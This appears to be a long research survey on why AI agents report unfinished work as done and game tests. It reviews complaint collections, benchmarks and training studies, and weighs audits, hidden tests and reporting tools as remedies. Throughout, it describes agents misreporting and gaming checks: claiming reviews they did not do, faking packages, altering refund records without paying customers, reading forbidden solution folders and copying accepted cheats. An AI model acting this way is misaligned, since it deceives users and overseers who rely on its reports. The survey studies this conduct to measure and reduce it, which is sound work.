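*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 complaints from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong about agents. According to the website, these are "Reports, not verified events". An AI classifier sorted them into categories, and a report can belong to more than one.

The classifier labelled 217 reports (6.0%) as reward hacking, 87 (2.4%) as "metric spoofing" and 45 (1.2%) as tampering with tests. Overeagerness was by far the largest named category, at 43.4%. The collection has no separate category for falsely reporting that work was done, so it can't be used to calculate how often that happens.

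A write-up with the same title nevertheless describes the whole collection as "over three thousand examples of reward hacking". Its argument is that an agent that oversteps its permissions is also pursuing what training rewarded, which is finishing the task. That may be true in some cases, but a user's complaint can't show how the agent was trained. The 6.0% figure is a better estimate of the share of reports that describe an agent gaming a measure.

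The classifier also judged that 40.7% of the incidents caused no real damage and that 3.4% were severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Because of that definition, the 3.4% isn't comparable with Transluce's 1.8%. People are also more likely to complain publicly about a disaster than about a small mistake.

### Email, calendars and refunds

Most of this evidence comes from programming. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities about research, writing and administrative work with agents, but the ones they found had fewer than 100 members and were largely inactive. In the survey, 55% of participants gave agents administrative tasks, but people seem to discuss such work less than programming where researchers can count their complaints.

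In one of the study's office examples, an agent connected to a user's Gmail account said it couldn't email anyone. In another, an agent said it could only view calendar events, then created one a few messages later. Both agents understated their abilities. A preference for completion signals wouldn't explain this, because an agent that says it can't do a task forgoes the signal.

A third example is closer to false completion. An agent was processing customer refunds through a company's payment system. It had handled about a dozen correctly when the company changed its access keys and the payment system began to return errors. The agent then edited the refund records directly in the database, without sending the customers any money. The user discovered this in a routine audit, but a count of refund records would not have revealed it.

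These examples are weaker evidence than a log. The Gmail case is a paraphrase of a Reddit post. GPT-5.1 wrote the calendar and refund cases as survey scenarios, using 10 to 15 real reports for each category and changing the identifying details. They illustrate the kinds of thing users describe but don't document particular incidents.

### Why laboratory rates are so different

In OverclaimBench, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 35.9% of runs. This is about 20 times the rate of severe overselling in Transluce's public sessions, but almost the same as the rate of any overselling in those sessions.

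| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Test runs with a false claim of a complete review | 35.9% |
| Transluce | Public sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Public sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Problems developers objected to that involved misreported work | 22.58% |
| Gong and colleagues | Pull requests whose description clearly didn't match the code | 1.7% |
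| Mittal and colleagues | Failures reported on Reddit that involved misreported work | 10.3% |

The similarity between the first two rows is probably a coincidence. Smyth and colleagues counted only false claims to have read everything. Transluce's judge counted any misleading statement about the state of the work, including unverified claims that might be true.

Transluce's severe cases don't match OverclaimBench's false claims either. OverclaimBench would count one false claim for an agent that said it had read 240 proofs but opened only one, and one for an agent that said it had read 519 documents but overlooked one. Transluce would probably class the first as severe, because the agent described work that never happened, but might treat the second as an honest mistake.

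The rate of overselling also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per session. An OverclaimBench run ends with one report, whereas an agent in a long coding session may make dozens of claims. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being oversold, a session with 43 claims has about a 35% chance of containing at least one oversold claim.

Task difficulty probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. OverclaimBench consists of long reviews, while many everyday sessions involve much smaller jobs. In Tang and colleagues' data, the median session had three user messages in Cursor and five in Claude Code, although a short conversation can still involve a long task.

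Ryan Greenblatt, who works with agents on difficult research tasks, writes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that agents mostly oversell their work on larger or harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. This is one researcher's experience, but benchmark results suggest that cheating follows a similar pattern. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

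The mix of tasks could greatly affect how often an agent makes false claims. Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks are long reviews, and it makes a false claim on 36% of those and on none of the rest. Its overall rate would be 1.8%. The same agent could therefore look very unreliable in a laboratory but fairly reliable in a week of ordinary work. A user who gave it only long reviews would see a rate close to the laboratory one.

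The models also differed. Most of Transluce's public sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, while Smyth and colleagues tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Nobody ran the same models on both sets of tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the task.

Some of the figures depend on users noticing the problem. Tang and colleagues' count includes only problems that a developer complained about in the conversation, and a Reddit report requires someone to write a post. OverclaimBench's figures, by contrast, include false claims that would have fooled a user. Transluce's judge didn't depend on users either, but it had no list of unread files and had to work out from the log what was missing.

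The 1.8% figure probably underestimates how often agents in the public sessions reported work they hadn't done, because it leaves out cases that were neither flagrant nor consequential. The 34.7% figure is probably too high, because it includes claims that were merely unverified. Researchers could narrow this range by taking a random sample of ordinary sessions and checking each claim of completion against the files, as Smyth and colleagues did in the laboratory.

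## Competing explanations of why agents do this

An agent that reports unfinished work as finished may have learned to do so in training. It may also have lacked the ability or resources to finish, misunderstood what the user wanted, or copied a shortcut it had seen a system accept. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same agent.

The training explanation has three premises:

1. On tasks that are hard to check, graders can see only whether the work appears complete.
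2. Training therefore rewards agents for appearing to have finished.
3. The habit carries over to users' tasks, where nobody is giving out rewards.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives the main statement of this explanation in an essay from April 2026, and calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking".

### Unfinished work from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left out part of the work and then said it had finished. In its reports, it often listed everything it had done, sometimes with ticks, and omitted or played down what it hadn't done. For example, when Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a research paper and test some variations, it skipped substantial parts without saying so, although the instructions told it to be thorough.

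In another case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job while it works on another. It wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the model said it hadn't.

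The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were usually harder, so it was more likely to get them wrong, and a program couldn't easily check them. Greenblatt tentatively guesses that training rewarded the model for leaving out parts where it might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. On this view, the model has a collection of habits that each scored well in training, rather than a single, deliberate aim of appearing successful.

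These observations come from one person, Greenblatt, who often gives agents very hard tasks outside ordinary software engineering and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. Greenblatt expects people who work closely with an agent on typical code to see far fewer of these problems. The essay gives few counts and has no comparison group, so it is better evidence of what the behaviour looks like than of what causes it.

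### Do graders miss unfinished work?

Graders miss some false or misleading reports of success. Advani's AI judges were poor at spotting false successes. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating the agent had done.

But developers sometimes check whether work that looks successful really is. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software tasks in which a second model examined every submission that passed the tests. Submissions that it classified as successful hacks got no reward. Other AI judges compared groups of attempts to find gaps in the tests.

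Such a judge reduces the reward for cheating, but it may be less useful against omissions. Cheating often leaves suspicious code, whereas a skipped part can be detected only by checking the work against the task's requirements. The premise is therefore too strong if it means that graders measure *only* apparent completion. The weaker claim that they miss some omissions is much easier to defend.

### When training rewards a silent omission

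The weaker claim may be enough to explain this behavior. Suppose the last part of a task is hard, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the grader thinks the whole task is complete and 0 otherwise. If the agent attempts this part, it succeeds half the time, and the grader notices 80% of failures, so the average reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the agent silently skips the part and the grader notices only 20% of such omissions, the average reward is 0.8. If the agent admits that it skipped the part, the reward is 0.

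In general, let s be the chance of success, f the share of failed attempts that the grader notices, and g the share of silent omissions that it notices. Skipping earns more than trying if

g < (1 − s) × f.

In the example, the grader would have to notice more than 40% of omissions before trying earned more reward on average than skipping. If the agent succeeded 90% of the time, a detection rate above 8% would be enough. This kind of training should therefore favour skipping mainly on parts that the agent often gets wrong and the grader can't easily check, which is the pattern in Greenblatt's essay. It should also discourage the agent from admitting omissions unless the grader gives some credit for honesty.

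The real values of f and g are unknown, so this shows only how the habit could arise. The evidence is better for training on tests, where researchers can watch the habit develop. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that AI developers have begun to see reward hacking when they train models on software tasks. Cursor's coding model also learned to avoid attempts that would probably lower its reward.

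Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, examined what a model learns before it starts to cheat. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. The pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. The pass rate on a complete set, not used in training, peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

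At each stage, the researchers showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it exploited any loophole. The model's answers improved in that order:

| Development | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explains how to exploit a loophole | 103 |
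| Cheats in a sustained way | 164 |

At step 40, the model's reasoning treated 82% of cheating solutions as correct. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that the solution was wrong in 74% of cases. False completions could therefore begin as honest mistakes and continue to earn the same reward after the model can recognise that the work is wrong.

This knowledge also seems to contribute to the cheating. When Beigi and colleagues suppressed the patterns of internal activity associated with it, the cheating rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. But the researchers had planted the loopholes, and the model exploited tests rather than skipping unchecked work.

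Flawed tests also don't always teach a model to cheat. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and its *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected.

### Does the habit carry over to users' tasks?

Whether a habit of cheating carries over, even from one coding problem to another, depends on the model. EleutherAI suspects that its Qwen 3 models tend not to transfer the habit. GPT-OSS models transferred it much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples of cheating.

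In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

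The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what the grader supposedly wanted. It had broken the promise at about the same high rate before it saw any of the documents, so it was apparently already acting as if completion was what counted. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions also followed the grader more often on trivial style choices unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks.

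This result is good evidence that training can make a model favour a grader over its developer. It's weaker evidence about products, because o3's users never received these versions of the model. It also supports a slightly different explanation from Greenblatt's. A model that ends every report with a row of ticks out of habit might keep doing so whatever it believed about the grader, and this test would miss the habit.

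Better grading late in training may hide a habit without removing it. After about 180 steps, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of their model to the complete tests, and its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But it could still explain the loopholes as well as before. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Because the model resumed cheating only after more training, this doesn't show that it would cheat when working for a user.

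InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later showed more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Together with the o3 results, this makes some carry-over likely, though how much survives the rest of a commercial model's training is less clear.

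### Inability and context limits

An agent may skip the hard parts of a task because it can't do them or because it is running out of context. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before it would have filled its context window. Opus 4.6, with a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the larger window.

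But Opus 4.6 tended to stop after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well before the limit. In OverclaimBench, agents skipped files even when the whole collection would have filled only a small part of the context window. A real shortage of room can't explain either case.

Context limits may also be part of the training explanation. If a model gets no reward when it hits the limit during training, stopping early is safer, and the model could keep doing so after its developer enlarges the context window. Greenblatt suggests this as one possible cause, along with length penalties.

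Inability explains why agents skip work better than it explains why they don't mention skipping it. When Greenblatt had an agent set up some new computers, the setup script printed errors, but the agent said only that the task was done. When asked later, it readily said that the script had failed. In Zhang's study, the agent that reported a deleted test as converted had also noted the deletion in its reasoning.

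Inaccurate reports may also come from a lack of skill. After hundreds of thousands of tokens, an agent has to compare a long list of requirements with a long record of its own work, and it could honestly lose track of something. This explanation is plausible when one item out of fifty is missing, but much less plausible when an agent opened one proof out of 240 and said it had read them all.

### Unclear instructions

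Many of Greenblatt's tasks had loose specifications, so an agent could have thought it was supposed to do only part of the work. The asynchronous conversion counts against this explanation. The written plan made the goal clear, and the model agreed afterwards that it hadn't reached that goal. When it then got an explicit instruction to remove the old versions, it again did only part of the job and didn't say so.

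Instructions can still encourage early stopping. When Greenblatt gave an agent a budget, it used the budget as an excuse to finish early. But agents also cited nonexistent time constraints that nothing in the user's wording had suggested.

Other studies show that the form of a request matters. For instance, when Guo and colleagues stopped requiring a fixed answer format, far fewer failures went unreported, though many still did.

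Keeping the task fixed and changing only the warning is one way to measure how much the wording matters. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable cheats in realistic computer tasks and varies how much the prompt says about them. Unclear instructions would be a good explanation if a general request for honest work prevented cheats that the prompt didn't describe, while a trained habit would be more likely if agents avoided only the cheats that the prompt named.

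### Copying an accepted shortcut

An agent may also cut corners because it has seen another agent do so and get credit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special code for the test inputs and, if the task was impossible, required the agent to write "ABORT" and explain why, so unclear instructions are a poor explanation for cheating here.

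Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because agents could see a teammate's cheat only on problems where someone had already cheated, and those problems may have been easier to cheat on. Vaid got a better comparison from an experiment that controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained.

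| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

A single example had a large effect. But 44% of the GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated without an example to copy, and another experiment suggests why. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only four of 68 cheated when they had an empty team record and no such sentence. The sentence only told agents what the completion signal was and didn't mention cheating, so imitation doesn't explain this part of the effect.

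Vaid considers two reasons why an accepted cheat spreads. It may act as permission, or it may simply show agents a method that works. Both have some support. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, so permission matters. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one of these attempts still cheated.

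The effect was also strongest within one conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Imitation helps explain how one bad result spreads through a shared project, but it can't explain the first cheat in a team, or why agents working alone in OverclaimBench claimed to have read files they hadn't opened. Training probably also affects how readily a model copies. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time.

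### What happens when someone asks?

When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. An agent that can recognize unfinished work that easily probably had the information it needed to report honestly. This is evidence against inability and unclear instructions as explanations, and it is consistent with a habit of writing reports that look complete.

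But a direct question can also hint to the agent that something is wrong. Greenblatt mentions an agent that, when asked to look for problems where there were none, kept asking where the problem was. To test for this effect, an experimenter could ask the same question after complete and incomplete tasks. If agents said "no" after 95% of incomplete tasks and 5% of complete ones, they could clearly distinguish the two. If the figures were 95% and 80%, they would mostly be responding to the hint in the question.

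Other models have been less forthcoming. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated in at least some runs, including by looking up answers online and attacking systems outside the task. Most wouldn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Admitting to a broken rule may differ from admitting that a task is unfinished, especially if training penalised rule-breaking. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict, but users can't count on an admission.

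Changing one feature of a task at a time would distinguish between the explanations better than questioning the agent, because each explanation predicts that a different change will help most.

| Change | Explanation that predicts the largest improvement |
|---|---|
| Give the agent a larger context window for the same work | Context limits |
| List every required part in the prompt | Unclear instructions |
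| Remove accepted shortcuts from the shared record | Imitation |
| Retrain the model with a grader that catches omissions | Training |

The last change is the most expensive, and outside researchers can't make it to a commercial model. They could use an open model instead, provided they tested it on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

### Do newer models do this less?

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that by April 2027 the behaviour in the essay would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using agents, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the new models as the essay's tasks were for Opus. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work.

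Opus 4.6 finished more of its work than the other Opus model but seemed to cheat more, perhaps because Greenblatt had started using it on tasks that made cheating more likely. According to the essay, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models.

The AI Security Institute's results from July 2026 show no steady improvement at OpenAI either. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Differences that small could be due to chance. The institute believes cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on how capable it is.

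More recent results look better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article from 6 December 2026, describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The report is almost certainly the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched that week. Its reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

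| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The lowest rates are encouraging, and both Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But most of the table compares companies rather than generations. We also can't compare GPT-6.2's rates with the institute's figures for GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, because the tasks were different.

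A low rate of cheating also doesn't mean that an agent finishes its work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the highest exploit rate was 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%, but Anthropic and Cognition found that it wrapped up tasks too early.

OverclaimBench, from September 2026, is closer to what Greenblatt described. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 100 reviews, but Smyth and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so we can't tell whether Opus 5 improved on them. They also didn't test Opus 5.5, which has done well on tests for cheating.

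The 70% forecast still looks reasonable with four months left, but the measurements can't yet confirm it. The behaviour seems less likely to almost disappear by April, given how often Opus 5 overclaimed. A fair comparison would give Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 the same reviews, then give Opus 5.5 longer ones that are as hard for it as the originals were for Opus 4.5.

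## Better targets and checks, and what they cost

Task neglect, partial completion and false completion need different remedies. Neglect can be addressed by giving the task higher priority, but catching a false report requires someone to compare it with the work.

### Getting long tasks started

Weighting tasks by value is the most direct remedy for task neglect, and rough weights are often good enough. When nobody knows what a task is worth, another option is to raise its priority the longer it waits, as operating systems do to share a processor among programs.

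The agent in the earlier example works a 40-hour week and has one 20-hour task, plus 40 new one-hour tasks every Monday. If it maximises the number of tasks it completes, it ranks them by completions per hour, which is 1 for a short task and 0.05 for the long one. The company could add 0.25 to a task's priority for each full week it waits.

| Monday of week | Priority of new short tasks | Priority of the long task |
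|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The long task starts on the Monday of week 5. Over the five weeks, the agent finishes 181 tasks instead of 200, but their total value is 280 instead of 200. Even if the queue keeps growing, the long task goes ahead of every short task that arrives at least four weeks after it, so it can't wait forever.

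This rule ignores value, which is both its advantage and its main drawback. The agent could have investigated the supplier's overcharging in week 1 if someone had known that it was worth 100. If the long task were worth only 5, the rule would still start it in week 5, and the total would be 185 instead of 200.

An agent that controls its own tickets can also defeat the rule. If it splits each short task into four 15-minute tickets, their priority rises to 4 and the long task waits until week 17. If it labels the short tasks as five-minute jobs, the long task waits until week 49. It could also close the long task every three weeks and open a new ticket for the same work, which resets the waiting time. The company can prevent most of this by having separate software set durations, count waiting time from the original request and hand out tasks in order.

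Splitting the long task itself is less of a problem. Twenty pieces of one hour each would immediately have the same priority as the new short tasks, and a higher priority a week later. Any piece the agent skipped would keep rising in priority unless the agent falsely marked it as done.

Reserving time is simpler. If the company sets aside ten hours a week for long tasks, the agent finishes the investigation in two weeks and completes 61 tasks instead of 80. But the company has to guess how many hours to reserve, and an agent could fill those hours by bundling ten easy requests into one "project". These figures come from arithmetic, not from real agents.

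### Hidden tests and stated coverage

Hidden tests can reveal partial completion because an agent can't tailor its work to tests it can't see. But hiding every test also removes feedback the agent needs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a finding that hiding tests reduced both cheating and legitimate completions. Showing the agent some tests and hiding the rest is a reasonable compromise.

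Better tests also need repeated repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. The researchers asked three leading models to find ways to cheat, and the models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. One task accepted fake packages, processes and program files, so blocking one of these would have left the others open. Because the models were asked to cheat, these figures don't show how often they would do so unprompted.

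For work without tests, such as a review of 240 files, the report can include a measure of how much the agent covered. Software can calculate this from the agent's log, so the user needn't rely on the agent's own account. But coverage shouldn't be used as a reward, because an agent could raise it by opening every file and reading one line of each. Higher coverage also doesn't make agents report honestly on the reviews they leave incomplete. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, coverage rose, but 50.3% of the reviews that were still incomplete contained an overclaim.

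### Reports tied to records

Yang and colleagues propose that whenever an agent claims completion, it should state which version the claim covers, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unverified. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, then told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it. A faithful report would have described the simulated test and added, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

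An office agent that ticked "clients notified" would have to link the tick to the sent emails. This takes little extra work and lets a program check that the emails exist, though the program can't easily tell whether they went to the right clients or said the right thing.

An AI model can make some of those judgements. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra an agent's report, the record of the agent's work and a list of common reporting errors. They compared it with the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

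| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87% | 60% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

Some false alarms occurred because FaithDetector required too much proof. For instance, it flagged a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent hadn't checked for the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it. The researchers also warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

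Checking reports takes time, but so does sorting out an unfaithful claim later. After users challenged one, this took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the average.

A score that counts only false claims would favour vague reports. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring system with three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same credit for the task, but the accurate one should get the best reporting score. The researchers haven't tested whether such scores improve agents, and they warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach a model to evade it.

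### Audits during training

A thorough check may be too expensive to run on every task, so a company can check a sample. A random sample is best for estimating how often an agent cheats. For training, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that it matters which attempts the developer checks.

Researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems that contained a loophole, starting from a version that cheated in about a quarter of its attempts. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training compared them with one another, so a passing attempt was reinforced more strongly when few others passed. A single passing attempt gets a weight of 3.75, while eight passing attempts get 0.97 each. Catching a cheat therefore corrects the model's training most when few attempts at that problem have passed.

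Li and colleagues could check up to a third of the passing attempts. When they checked problems with the fewest passes first, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked problems in random order, 36% to 52% of attempts still involved cheating late in training, and when they checked single attempts at random, 46% to 56% did. The targeted method also needed only about half as many checks as either random method.

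The size of the penalty also mattered. A passing attempt scored 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a caught cheat also scored 0.5, all 16 attempts at a problem would score the same whenever every passing attempt was a caught cheat, and the problem would provide no training signal. The successful method scored a caught cheat at −2.5, below an ordinary failure, so training pushed the model away from cheating instead of toward it.

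In a second environment, a different model solved arithmetic puzzles. The targeted method used 28% as many checks as checking everything, and the held-out accuracy of the two approaches was within about two points. But Li and colleagues assume the thorough check is reliable. For many office tasks, the only thorough check is review by a person, who can also make mistakes.

### Penalties and screening

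A developer can penalise a suspicious attempt or leave it out of the training data. Cursor fixed its broken tool calls by switching from leaving such attempts out to penalising them.

Experiments with a similar programming loophole compared penalties with screening. With a perfect detector, both kept cheating below 1% without harming the model's programming. With less accurate detectors, penalties usually prevented more cheating, but they also hurt programming performance more because they sometimes punished honest solutions. Across all the detectors, the model was cheating more than 20% of the time by the end of four runs with screening and one with penalties.

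Screening can fail because it removes the cheat without discouraging related habits. In these experiments, the model still got credit for correct solutions that also tried to replace the tests, so those attempts kept becoming more common. Each setting had only three runs, and their results varied a lot.

### Warnings in prompts

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, but its effect depends on the task and the model. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to build programs that made predictions from tables of data. In one task, the same users appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's earlier results instead of predicting new ones. This raised the public score but didn't work on hidden data about new users.

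Two AI judges reviewed each run, and 57.1% of their judgements found reward hacking. That figure combines runs with and without a rule against such shortcuts. The rule lowered the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%, mostly because GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse, and four of the seven models showed no significant change. In a separate test, Prasad and colleagues asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. This didn't help, as the rate was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

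Warnings worked better in Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, where agents had to complete 89 computer tasks and could access a folder containing the solutions and tests. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni gave the agents increasingly specific warnings and recorded whether they opened these files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | There may be an information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
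|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column is probably the most realistic, because a company rarely knows the loophole in advance. A vague warning roughly halved the rate for four models but didn't lower it for Gemini. Even a precise ban can leave a gap. One GLM-5.2 agent, told not to read the folder, reasoned that running the programs in it might be allowed.

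The no-warning column includes some fairly innocent behaviour. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

The rule in BaitBench named the relevant shortcuts, so specific wording alone can't explain why warnings worked better in one test than in the other. Opening a forbidden folder clearly breaks the rule, whereas looking up a user's earlier results can seem like ordinary data analysis. A ban may therefore work best when the agent can easily recognise which actions it covers.

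### A way to say that the task can't be done

Matter gave agents software projects that needed a package they couldn't legitimately obtain. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. In an existing system called SetupX, all 16 runs did one or the other when the prompt had no rule against it, and 15 of 24 did with an explicit rule. Some agents quoted the rule and broke it anyway. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

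Matter then built a simpler agent and tried several remedies with two models, using 16 runs for each combination.

| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus runs that cheated | GPT-5.6 Luna runs that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and the general policy | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that bans fake packages | 2 | 0 |
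| A strict ban in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The strict ban, plus a tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

The strict ban alone stopped most of Qwen's cheating, but the 13 runs that didn't cheat continued until they reached the step limit. Once Qwen had a tool that ended the run, it reported the failure in 15 of 16 runs. Reporting the failure this way saves computing time and prevents a false success. On a control project that agents could set up honestly, every run succeeded under every remedy.

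A larger study supports combining a policy with a reporting tool. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Cheating fell from 23.6% of runs to 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with a written policy and 5.3% with both. A short instruction in the prompt reduced it only to 16.9%. The combination had no detectable effect on cost or the share of problems solved. All the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models.

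The tool on its own helped in Gomez's study but not in Matter's, where neither model used it. The tasks and models differed, so the reason isn't clear. An office can copy the combination with little work by adding a "could not complete" status to its ticket system and listing the shortcuts it doesn't allow. Someone then has to read the reports, and neither study counted that time.

### Training models to admit shortfalls

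In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They report that the habit carried over to a very different situation, in which the model had secretly pursued a second objective. Questioning the model detected that objective with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model. But the model made these admissions when asked, and a user who reads "Done" may not ask.

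Some evidence from commercial models is also encouraging. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. The company had taken measures to reduce deception in the newer model, but the two models also differed in other ways, so the measures may not explain the whole drop.

How often a model admits failure can depend largely on chance if training doesn't reward it for doing so. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

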